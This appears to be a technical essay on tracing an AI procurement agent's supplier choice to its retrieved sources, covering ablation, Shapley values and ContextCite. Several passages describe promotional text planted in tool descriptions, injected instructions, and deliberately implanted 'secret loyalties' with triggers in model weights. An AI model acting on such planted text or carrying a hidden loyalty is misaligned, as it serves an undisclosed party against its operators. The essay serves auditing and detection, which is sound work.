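# Tracing an AI agent's choice to its retrieved sources, and what the untraced remainder shows

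## The choice to be explained and the rival explanations

Context attribution is a family of methods for estimating which parts of a language model's input caused a given output. Researchers developed these methods mainly on question answering and summaries, where a user wants to know which passage led the model to make a statement. The same question arises for agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as a search engine or an ordering system, over one or more steps. When an agent picks a supplier after reading web pages and tool descriptions, its owner may want to know how much each text influenced the choice, and what to conclude if the texts had little influence.

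For example, a manufacturer might use an agent to buy spare parts. The agent needs a batch of valves and can order from two suppliers, Alder and Birch, each of which provides a tool for placing orders. Three texts are relevant to the choice. Source 1 is Alder's description of its own tool, in which Alder claims to deliver faster than any rival. Source 2 is a review on a trade site that repeats the claim. Source 3 is Birch's price page. The agent calls Alder's tool, and the manufacturer wants to know why it did not call Birch's.

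### Context and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. In the notation of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a response R with tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, given a context C and a query Q, has the probability

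p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

A tool call is also text. The agent writes the name of a tool and the details of the order, and software outside the model then places the order. So the choice between Alder and Birch depends on a few tokens. If the model gives Alder's name a probability of 0.8 and Birch's 0.15 when it is about to write the tool's name, the same agent with the same texts would order from Birch on roughly one run in seven. An explanation should therefore account for the gap between 0.8 and 0.15 more than for the outcome of a single draw.

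The model's weights and its context together determine those numbers. The weights are billions of values set by training, and they stay the same from one order to the next. The context is everything in the input on this run: the owner's instructions, the request, the agent's own earlier steps, and any text its tools have returned.

Software copies text fetched by a search tool, such as the review, into the model's input before the model computes the next token. Tool descriptions enter in the same way. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the common protocols give a model only a tool's name, a description of what it does and the format of its arguments. The model does not receive the code behind the tool or the supplier's delivery record. Alder's sales claim is part of the same sequence of tokens as the manufacturer's instructions.

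Every probability depends on both the weights and the context, so asking which one produced the order makes little sense. We can instead ask what would have happened if only the texts or only the model had been different. We can use context attribution to answer the question about the texts.

### Persuasion, familiarity and planted preferences

The most obvious explanation is that one of the sources persuaded the agent, where "persuaded" means only that the text raised the probability of calling Alder. Faghih and colleagues showed that one sentence can be enough. They gave models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one copy's description, calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and urging its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of test cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 66.9%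 and 8.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to influence.

The review could have worked in the same way, and it may not be independent of Alder. *Position* (2026), a paper on generative engine optimization (the rewriting of web content so that AI systems favour it), describes promotional material embedded in reviews and forums that models then retrieve as evidence. Some influences from the context don't involve a claim, such as the order in which options are listed. When Faghih and colleagues left both tool descriptions untouched, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The agent may likewise have chosen Alder because it came first.

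A different explanation is a trained preference, which is a tendency in the weights to favour an option, whatever its origin. If nobody planted it, it is an ordinary prior, typically familiarity with a well-known brand. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested for this in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They gave four models a shopping question and five product pages to rank. On one page, they replaced the brand, product names and web address with invented ones and kept the other content the same. The page ranked lower under the invented brand than under the real one. Rewriting its text in styles meant to attract AI systems, without changing the facts, barely improved its ranking.

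That last result seems to conflict with the tool experiments, where wording almost entirely determined the choice. The results probably differ because Faghih and colleagues added new claims and commands, and the tools they compared were otherwise identical.

An ordinary prior can also come from something other than familiarity. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and then, separately, to recommend one and to pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For running shoes, models most often name Nike but pick Brooks. Parikh then followed three open models through their training stages. The picks shifted by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, a late stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Yet the preference data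 mentioned almost no brands. In the 260,000 pairs used for one of the models, the better answer named the eventual pick only three times. Parikh suspects that the AI judges that marked the answers passed on their own tastes, but the evidence for this is only partial, and all three models come from one laboratory. The finding still matters for Alder's case because a model can acquire a marked preference for a lesser-known supplier late in training, from data that almost never mentions the supplier, without anyone intending it.

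An implanted preference is one that someone deliberately put into the weights. The most worrying form is a secret loyalty. The 2026 post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having one when someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a corporation, and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Someone could implant a preference through the rewards used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks in a training environment, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Whoever writes a shopping environment could score orders from Alder a little higher than equally good orders from Birch. Developers do train on components made by others, and *Fox in the Henhouse* demonstrates that such components can carry hidden behaviour into the trained system. Its demonstration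 covers reinforcement learning in general, not language models.

An implanted preference differs from an ordinary prior in its history. Two models could assign the same 0.8 to Alder on the same texts, one because its training data praised Alder and the other because somebody paid for the preference. Tracing the preference to a reward would not show that it was implanted, since *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that training that rewards better items can teach a model to favour the sites they tend to come from. Some cases are hard to classify. Parikh found that Anthropic's models recommend Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92% of their answers to a request for an AI assistant, against 15% for other companies' models. That may be a side effect of teaching a model what it is, or something closer to deliberate design.

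The remaining explanation, probably the most common, is that several of these causes acted together. A preference for Alder can affect the choice only if something in the context relates to it, even if that is just Alder's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that 12 models' preferences for particular sources affect which news stories, research papers and product sellers they choose, and warns that an attacker could exploit this by impersonating a trusted brand. Such an attack works through the text, but only because the weights already favour the impersonated brand. An implanted preference may likewise have no effect until a trigger, meaning some feature of the context such as a particular phrase, activates it. If Alder's tool description contained the phrase, both the description and the weights would be necessary for the order.

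How the causes combine also depends on how close the options are. Chu and Hou, in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), found that brand preference almost entirely decided the choice when products were otherwise identical, but stopped dominating once any difference in quality appeared. This seems to conflict with the result of Monaco and colleagues, who found that a name mattered among five real and differing pages, though a name can lower a page's rank without deciding which page wins. If Alder and Birch sell the same valve on the same terms, slight familiarity with one of them or one boastful sentence could decide the choice.

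The manufacturer needs to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. If the tool description caused the choice, the manufacturer can strip promotional language from descriptions, drop the review and keep the model. If the cause was an ordinary prior, it could hide supplier names from the agent or accept the bias, since a familiar brand may be familiar for good reasons. If the preference was implanted, the manufacturer has reason to distrust the model even in decisions unrelated to valves, and to find out who had access to its training. Treating an implanted preference by cleaning the sources would leave it in place for every other customer of the same model. Withdrawing a sound model over one line of marketing copy would waste money and cast suspicion on people who did nothing wrong.

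### What caused a choice and what supports it

"Attribution" has two meanings in this field, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, as a citation does. Contributive attribution, the kind useful here, finds sources that caused the output.

Corroborative and contributive methods give different results when a model misreads a source. Suppose Birch's price page lists a box of twelve valves for 48 euros, or 4 euros each. The agent takes 48 euros as the price of one valve and writes that Alder is cheaper at 9 euros each. A corroborative method looks for a source that supports the statement "Alder is cheaper" and finds none. A contributive method should give Birch's price page a high score, because without that page the agent would have had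 no price to misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a misread fact in the same way to explain why they looked for causes.

A source can also support a statement without influencing the agent's choice. The review supports the statement that Alder delivers fastest, so a corroborative method would list it. But the review may have contributed nothing to the choice, if the agent would have called Alder based on the tool description alone. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, distinguishes influence from support because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

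Corroborative attribution also cannot show whether a trained preference influenced the choice. Worledge and colleagues note that a corroborative set does not depend on the model, since the same sources would support the same output from another model. If the manufacturer's model were replaced with one trained to favour Alder, and it wrote the same words, the citations would not change. Most systems that ask a model to cite its sources provide this kind of attribution, so a footnote pointing to the review is no evidence that the review influenced the agent's choice.

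Worledge and colleagues originally limited contributive attribution to training data and defined it by comparing the model with a counterfactual one trained without the source in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the idea to the context, where the comparison takes far less computation because the weights stay fixed. They remove a source from the input and measure how the probability of the output changes. Unlike the earlier definition, this method does not directly address what training contributed, which has to be inferred from what the texts leave unexplained.

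### From an unattributed choice to a trained preference

That inference already appears in the literature. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a model that generates a statement from knowledge it learned in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, without using the context. They write that context attribution would indicate this by attributing the statement to no part of the context. They offer this on the paper's first page to illustrate what the method is for, not as an experimental result.

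Seekr, a company that sells context attribution as part of a platform for running agents, tells its customers to interpret results using the same idea. In developer documentation modified on 9 July 2026, Seekr says that the model generated any segments of a response with no strong sources from prior knowledge, and calls this "expected behavior, not an error". Seekr is more careful in its overview of the feature, modified a day earlier, where it says that low scores across all sources "may indicate" reliance on prior knowledge and that the method does not guarantee causal relationships in all cases. It also recommends the feature there for audits and for confirming that responses rest on retrieved sources.

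Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim that if a statement came from the model's weights, the sources will score low. Seekr claims the converse, that if the sources score low, the statement came from the weights. The converse does not follow from the first claim, because sources could score low for other reasons, so it needs its own evidence.

Both claims also concern knowledge, such as a fact that the model could state without looking it up. The manufacturer is trying to explain a choice, and would have to take the reasoning further. Suppose that the three sources account for only a small part of the model's lean towards Alder. To conclude that somebody tampered with the model, the manufacturer must infer first that the rest came from the weights, then that the weights supplied a preference for Alder in particular, and then that someone put that preference there on purpose. Neither Cohen-Wang and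 colleagues nor Seekr goes beyond the first of these steps.

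## Choosing the decision, the score and the sources to test

Before the manufacturer can claim that the three sources account for only a small part of the model's lean towards Alder, it has to choose which part of the agent's output to explain, how to express it as a number, which pieces of text to remove, and what to put in their place. Reasonable people could make these choices differently and get different results for the same order.

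### Which part of the output to explain

The manufacturer wants to know why the agent ordered from Alder, so the target (the piece of output to explain) is the tool name. If the agent instead placed all orders through one purchasing tool and named the supplier in an argument, the target would be that argument.

The other details of the order, such as the quantity and the delivery address, are arguments too, and they can have different causes. Suppose the context also holds the confirmation of an earlier order for 200 valves, and the agent again orders 200. Without the confirmation, it might order 50 but still call Alder's tool with a probability of 0.8. Anyone who scored the whole call would see a large effect from the confirmation and could mistake it for a reason the agent chose Alder. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) score the tool and each argument separately in *Auditing Provenance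 Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They give the example of an email agent with an outdated address in its context. The address competes with the correct recipient but doesn't affect the decision to send an email.

Scoring the whole message makes sense if the manufacturer wants to know where the agent's written justification came from. If it wants to trace the choice itself, changes in the other tokens obscure the change in the few that name the supplier, because a message's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose two of the message's 60 tokens name the supplier. Removing the review lowers the log-probability of those two by 1.2 in total, and that of each other token by 0.02 because the wording now fits slightly less well. The other 58 tokens then contribute 1.16, about half of the measured effect.

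Averaging over tokens does not fix this, since it shrinks the 1.2 to 0.02 per token, but it does make messages of different lengths comparable. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a defence against instructions hidden in retrieved text, divides by length for that reason.

Reasoning that the agent writes before the call can also hide a source's influence. After "Alder delivers fastest, so I will use Alder", the tool name is almost certain whatever the sources contain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who score a selected part of a response with the earlier part held fixed, warn about this effect. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", attribution of the second sentence may find no source, because the first already gives the birth year. Likewise, the manufacturer could find that no source influenced the tool name even though the review had prompted the reasoning.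 It can instead score the point where the agent first commits to a supplier, or have the agent write its reasoning afresh in each condition and count how often it chooses each supplier.

### Scoring a choice between options

The simplest score is the log-probability of the recorded output. The manufacturer keeps the output fixed, changes the context and has the model recompute the probability. If the model wrote a new answer each time, the scores would be for different strings. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) applies this method to tools, holding fixed the answer the model gave with every tool available.

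Log-probability works poorly for a choice between options because it also changes with anything that makes the agent more or less likely to order at all. Suppose a stock report in the context makes the order look urgent. Without it, the agent would often ask a question instead of ordering, which would halve the probability of Alder from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of Birch from 0.15 to 0.075. The log-probability of Alder would fall by 0.69, even though the report gave no reason to prefer Alder to Birch. The log-odds score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen option's probability to that of a named alternative, would stay at log(0.8/0.15) = 1.67.

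In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) make a similar argument for naming an alternative. Why a model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" is a different question from why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking". They report that explanations without an alternative usually point to the token just before the predicted one.

Log-odds also show changes near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability. The same rise adds about 9.2 to the log-odds, if the alternative is everything else the model might write. A review may therefore change the log-odds a lot even when the agent is almost sure of Alder with or without it, and this change could matter once other evidence changes.

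The choice of score changes results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes experiments that altered the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an older model. The effect was more concentrated on one position in the text when measured by probability than by log-odds. Liao and colleagues ranked their test cases by how much unauthorised text was involved in the score, first using log-odds and then log-probability. The rank correlation was 0.63, and only 37% of the cases in the top fifth stayed there. Averaging the log-odds over tokens instead of summing them barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.99), probably because their targets were short.

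A score against one named alternative can miss a source's effect on other options. If a source warns against a third supplier, Cedar, removing that source could shift probability to Cedar from Alder and Birch in equal proportion, leaving the log-odds of Alder against Birch unchanged. If there are several serious rivals, the manufacturer should compute a score against each.

Tool names also often begin with the same tokens. A model choosing between order_alder and order_birch decides at the first token where the names differ. The log-odds there equal the difference between the logits of the two differing tokens, where logits are the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes this for a choice between two people's names.

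### When the model returns no probabilities

Many commercial models return only text. One workaround is to score how similar the new output is to the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, found that for summarization and question answering, some similarity scores gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities. But general similarity is a poor measure of a choice, because "order from Alder" and "order from Birch" are different choices expressed in very similar text.

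Liao and colleagues asked closed models whether the context supported a proposed answer, and scored the probability of "yes" against "no". Only GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o returned usable probabilities. Removing the unauthorised text affected GPT-4o-mini more in cases that open models had marked as strongly affected (3.7) than in the others (3.0). GPT-4o showed no such difference.

Kim and colleagues compute their scores on a smaller open model instead of the agent's own. That may suit their purpose, because a hidden instruction tends to influence many models. It doesn't help test for a suspected preference in the agent's weights, because the smaller model has different weights.

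The most direct method is to run the agent many times in each condition and count how often it picks Alder. The cost depends on the size of the change. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, with p̄ as their average, the usual formula for the number of runs per condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm in one experiment in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so four experiments in five would detect a real fall of this size. For a fall from 70% to 50%, the numerator is (1.358 + 0.570)² ≈ 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is about 93 runs per condition. Testing the full context, the context with all three sources removed, and the context with each source removed on its own requires five conditions, or about 465 runs. A fall from 70% to 65% would need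 nearly 1,400 runs per condition.

Even 93 runs are only enough to detect the larger fall. If the observed rates were 70% and 50%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 6 to 34 points. The runs must also use the same sampling settings as the real agent. If the software always takes the most probable token, repeating a run adds little information, and the count shows only whether the choice flipped.

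### Which texts to test and which to leave alone

A unit is the smallest piece of text that the manufacturer removes on its own. Testing whole documents takes little compute and matches the available remedies, since the manufacturer can drop a review or block a site. But a document can contain opposing influences. If Birch's price page lists a low price and a long delivery time, their effects could cancel out and the page would seem irrelevant.

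Testing individual sentences separates such influences, but it requires more tests and creates more cases where one sentence depends on another. Seekr's tool splits context into sentences by default and offers larger chunks for speed. Single words are finer still, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their scores predicted the effect of removals less well for words than for sentences, perhaps because words depend more strongly on one another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first score paragraphs or sentences, then split only the most influential ones into phrases or words.

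Tool descriptions also need to be split into parts. Removing Alder's whole description deletes both the boast about delivery and the information that the tool orders valves, so the manufacturer should test the boast separately.

Every test also leaves some of the context in place. The usual exceptions are:

- the system prompt, where the owner may have written "prefer established suppliers";
- the user's request, which may stress speed;
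- memory of earlier orders;
- the names of the options;
- the order in which the tools appear.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues exclude the prompt template, and sometimes the question, from the sources they test. Liao and colleagues keep the system instructions, tool descriptions and output format fixed. Fixing the tool descriptions would be a mistake in Alder's case, because its description contains a sales claim. It makes sense to leave the request in place, since without it the agent has nothing to decide. List order is easy to test and can have a large effect, as Faghih and colleagues showed with identical tools. The manufacturer can score the choice once with Alder listed first and once with Birch first, then average the two scores.

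### What to put in place of a removed source

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text. Deletion adds no new wording, but it shortens the context, moves the later text forward and can change the meaning of what remains. Their example is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. If the review's text is deleted but its headline stays, the agent may still read that Alder is fastest. The agent may also avoid a tool with no description because it looks odd next to one with a full description.

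A placeholder such as "[review unavailable]" keeps the structure and shows that a source existed, but it may also make the agent more cautious or lead it to search again. Liao and colleagues compared deletion with placeholders on 90 targets. The average share of the influence that involved unauthorised text was almost the same, 35.8% with deletion and 35.3% with placeholders, but for individual targets the share differed between the two methods by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The manufacturer has a single order to explain, so it can't rely on the two averages being close.

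The third option is a neutral text of equal length, such as a similar review that describes Alder's packaging and makes no claim about speed. This keeps length and position roughly constant and gives the model a more ordinary input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend matched replacements over blanking, partly because blanking tends to push a model further from the inputs it normally handles. They write about replacing activity inside a model, but the same reasoning applies to text.

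A matched replacement tests only what differs between the two versions. Swapping one review of Alder for another measures the effect of the speed claim but misses any advantage Alder gains from having a review at all. Whether a replacement is neutral is also a matter of judgement, since praise for sturdy packaging may itself help Alder. If deleting the review and replacing it with a neutral text give similar scores, the result probably does not depend on the replacement. If the scores differ, the manufacturer should report both.

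### The context share

With these decisions made, one number can summarise how much the tested sources contributed together:

context share = (score with all sources − score with none) / score with all sources

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses a similar fraction to measure how far a change inside a model reduces the log-odds between two names. Suppose that removing all three sources lowers Alder's probability from 0.8 to 0.75 and raises the alternative's from 0.15 to 0.20. The log-odds score falls from 1.67 to 1.32, so the context share is 0.21. The same calculation with Alder's plain probability would give 0.06, so a context share means little unless it is reported with the score used.

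The fraction has a natural reading only when the score with all sources is clearly above zero and the score with none lies between zero and that value. These invented figures show what happens otherwise:

| Alder and Birch, all sources | Alder and Birch, no sources | Scores | Context share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.15 | 0.75 and 0.20 | 1.67 and 1.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 and 0.15 | 0.30 and 0.65 | 1.67 and −0.77 | 1.46 |
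| 0.80 and 0.15 | 0.90 and 0.06 | 1.67 and 2.71 | −0.62 |
| 0.48 and 0.46 | 0.44 and 0.50 | 0.04 and −0.13 | 4.0 |

In the second row, Birch is more likely without the sources, so the sources reversed the choice, and the figure of 146% adds no useful information. In the third row, the sources together made Alder less likely. In the last row, the two options are almost equally likely, so the denominator is close to zero and a shift of four points in each probability produces an absurd share. In such cases the manufacturer should report the two scores and leave out the share.

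A share near zero can also result from large effects that cancel, for example if the review favours Alder and the price page favours Birch to the same degree. Scoring each source individually would show this.

A "no sources" condition still gives the model some context. Liao and colleagues' emptiest condition includes the task and the available tools, and the manufacturer's would include the request, the system prompt and the names Alder and Birch. The remaining 1.32 is therefore a lean produced by that text and the model's weights together.

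## Removing sources and measuring the change

The context share takes only two measurements, one with all the sources and one with none, but it does not show how much each source contributed. To divide the change among them, the manufacturer has to remove some sources and keep others. Three sources allow eight combinations. Ablation methods differ mainly in which combinations they test and how they turn the results into scores. The computation they need is usually counted in model calls. Each call runs the model once over one version of the context to get the probability of the recorded output. This takes less computation than a full run of the agent, because the model doesn't have to write anything.

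Suppose the manufacturer has measured all eight log-odds scores for Alder over Birch. As before, source 1 is Alder's tool description, source 2 is the review, and source 3 is Birch's price page. The scores are invented and replace the earlier ones.

| Sources present | Log-odds score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.1 |
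| all three | 2.3 |

The agent is about ten times as likely to name Alder as Birch with all three sources, and about 1.6 times as likely with none. The sources together add 1.8 to the score, so the context share is 1.8/2.3, or 78%.

### Removing one source at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The manufacturer removes one source, measures the score, puts the source back and moves on to the next. If v stands for the log-odds score of a given set of sources, then

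leave-one-out score of source i = v(all sources) − v(all sources except i)

This takes n + 1 calls for n sources, so four here. The tool description and the review each score 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2. The price page scores 2.3 − 2.7 = −0.4 because its presence makes Alder less likely. These scores sum to zero, but removing all three sources lowers the log-odds by 1.8.

The gap comes from redundancy, meaning that two or more sources carry the same information. The claim that Alder delivers fastest appears in both the description and the review. When the manufacturer removes one source, the agent can still read the claim in the other, so the score barely moves. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which an injected instruction and a genuine announcement both give the release date of a television series. Removing either leaves the model's answer almost unchanged.

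Leave-one-out still correctly measures the effect of removing a single source. If the manufacturer dropped the review and kept everything else, the log-odds would fall by 0.2. But the sum of the scores doesn't measure the influence of the whole context. Anyone who treated it that way here would report a context share of zero instead of 78%, and might start looking for the cause in the model's weights.

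*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap. Attackers also repeat their instructions. When Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents, leave-one-out found only 13% to 18% of the malicious passages.

The manufacturer can also run the test in the other direction, starting from no sources and adding one. The description alone raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 2.5, a gain of 2.0, and so does the review. The price page lowers them by 0.4. These scores sum to 3.6, twice the true total, because the scores for the description and the review both include their shared claim about delivery.

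### Shapley values

A Shapley value averages over the cases between these two extremes. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's gains among its players. To apply it to sources, the manufacturer would add them to an empty context one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and repeat this for every possible order. A source's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all the orders.

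Three sources can arrive in six orders. The tool description adds 2.0 to the score in the three orders where it arrives before the review, and 0.2 in the three where it arrives after. Its Shapley value is therefore (3 × 2.0 + 3 × 0.2)/6 = 1.1. The review's value is also 1.1, by the same calculation. The price page lowers the score by 0.4 in every order, so its value is −0.4.

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set of sources, S, arrives before source i:

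φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

Shapley values always sum to the true total, here 1.1 + 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Every order begins with no sources and ends with all of them, so the changes along the way add up to the whole difference. This makes Shapley values better than leave-one-out for dividing a context share. But adding or removing the review changes the log-odds by either 2.0 or 0.2, depending on whether the description is present, so the review's Shapley value of 1.1 is not the effect of any change the manufacturer could make.

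Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every combination of sources, which takes 2ⁿ calls for n sources. That is eight calls for three sources, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. For larger contexts, researchers usually draw a few random orders in which to add the sources and average the results. Each order takes about n calls, and using fewer orders makes the estimates noisier.

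The meaning of a Shapley value depends on what counts as a player and how the score is defined. *AgentSHAP* (2025) treats an agent's tools as the players. It removes whole tools and measures how similar the agent's new response is to the original, so it needs no access to probabilities. For the choice between Alder and Birch, this would give a trivial result, because the agent cannot order from Alder without Alder's tool. The tool would seem important even if its description had no influence on the agent's choice.

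*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values for single tokens without running the model on reduced contexts. It first stores every context token with the model's internal representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it looks up the stored tokens whose preceding words have the most similar representations. These neighbours vote on the next token, with closer neighbours counting for more. A set of context tokens is worth 1 if its vote yields the token that the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. For this kind of vote, an algorithm can find exact Shapley values in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens, instead of exponentially.

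The method is fast because it explains the vote instead of the language model, but this also restricts what it can find. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, only context tokens identical to the response token can get a positive score. This helps locate where a model got a date or a price. If the manufacturer applied the method to the name "Alder", it would find earlier occurrences of the name. The words "delivers faster than any rival" could not get a positive score, even if they determined the order.

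### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the number of calls by testing a random sample of combinations and learning to predict the rest. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on each reduced context and record the probability p of the original output.
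3. Convert p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). Unlike a probability, a logit has no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sources present, and use each source's weight as its score.

The logit is the log-odds of the output against everything else the model might have written. To explain a choice between two suppliers, the manufacturer can use the log-odds of Alder over Birch instead. The fitted model, which the literature calls a surrogate, is then

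predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is 1 if the source is present and 0 if not.

With only three sources, the manufacturer can fit this model to all eight combinations. Each weight is then the average score with the source present minus the average score with it absent. For the tool description, the averages are 2.4 and 1.3, so its weight is 1.1. The review's weight is also 1.1, and the price page's is −0.4. These weights equal the Shapley values.

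The linear fit and the Shapley formula agree in this example because no effect depends on all three sources being present together. A linear fit to all combinations gives equal weight to each set of other sources, while the Shapley formula gives equal weight to each order in which the sources could be added. If the log-odds rose by 1.0 only when all three were present, each source would have a Shapley value of 0.33 but a linear weight of 0.25, and the linear weights would sum to 0.75 instead of 1.0. Kernel SHAP weights the combinations unequally so that the linear fit returns Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weighting identified influential sources better, especially with few calls.

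In practice, ContextCite does not use an ordinary linear fit. It uses LASSO, which adds a penalty for large weights. In the software library that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

(1/2m) × Σ (measured score − predicted score)² + λ × Σ |wᵢ|

where m is the number of subsets tested and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pulls all the weights towards zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. The penalty makes sense if only a few sources matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true in summarization and question answering. The number of calls then grows in proportion to the number of influential sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number. Their main example is a response about the weather in Antarctica, drawn from a context of 98 sentences. They scored all 98 using 32 ablations and found that two sentences were mainly responsible.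 An ordinary linear fit could not have determined 98 weights from 32 measurements.

The penalty also changes the weights. If the manufacturer fits LASSO to the eight scores above with λ = 0.01, the setting Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, each weight moves 0.04 closer to zero, giving 1.06, 1.06 and −0.36. With λ = 0.1, each moves by 0.4, giving 0.7, 0.7 and 0. The price page then seems to have no effect, and the weights sum to 1.4 instead of the 1.8 they sum to without the penalty.

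LASSO tends to keep one of two closely correlated variables and drop the other, which could lead it to credit the description and ignore the review. ContextCite largely avoids this because it removes sources independently, so the presence of one in a random subset does not predict the presence of the other, even if their texts say the same thing. With only 32 subsets, however, the presence of two sources will be somewhat correlated by chance (typically by about 0.18 in either direction), and one may get more credit than its duplicate.

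A more serious problem arises when many sources repeat the same claim. Suppose a claim adds 2.0 to the log-odds, no matter how many times it appears. Removing one copy then matters only if all the other copies are missing. With two copies, that happens in half of the random subsets, and each copy gets a weight of 1.0. With seven copies, it happens in one subset out of 64, so each copy gets a weight of about 0.03. A penalty of λ = 0.01 reduces that to zero. All seven sources would appear irrelevant, although removing them together would lower the log-odds by 2.0.

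The surrogate's constant term, b, would also be misleading. Nearly every random subset contains at least one copy, so b would settle near 2.0, and the surrogate would predict a strong lean towards Alder even with no sources. Someone could easily mistake that for a preference in the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear assumption fails when many sources contain the same information. The manufacturer can avoid this mistake by directly measuring the score with no sources, which takes one more call.

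### Sources that work only in combination

Two sources can also have an effect only together, which is the opposite of redundancy. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text in the context says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. A model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. In the manufacturer's case, one page might say that holders of a certain certificate always deliver within a day, and another that Alder holds the certificate.

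A linear surrogate can't represent interactions between sources, because it gives each source the same effect whatever else is in the context. The table below compares two cases in which two sources together raise the log-odds by 2.0. In the first case, either source alone produces the full increase, while in the second the agent needs both.

| Measurement | Either source is enough | Both sources are needed |
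|---|---|---|
| Removing one from the full context | loses 0 | loses 2.0 |
| Adding one to an empty context | gains 2.0 | gains 0 |
| Shapley value of each source | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Linear weight of each source | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Shapley values and linear weights are the same whether the agent needs both sources or either one is enough. But the manufacturer can remove the effect by dropping one source in the first case, and has to drop both in the second. It can tell the cases apart by removing each source from the full context and also testing each on its own.

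It can also measure the interaction between two sources directly:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

With the price page left out, this is 2.7 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 = −1.8 for the tool description and the review. A negative result means the two sources together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, as duplicates do. When both sources raise the score, a positive result means they reinforce each other.

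There are nearly 5,000 pairs among 100 sources, and some effects involve three or more sources. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear surrogate with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees each fitted to the errors left by those before it. A tree can make the effect of one source depend on another, and the method extracts the strongest interactions from the fitted trees. This works with a limited number of calls because large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs. If three sentences matter together, some pair of them probably does too. The paper tests between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) calls, where n is the number of inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 sources. With more calls, the trees kept improving while LASSO levelled off, since a linear model can't represent interactions, however much data it is fitted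 to.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

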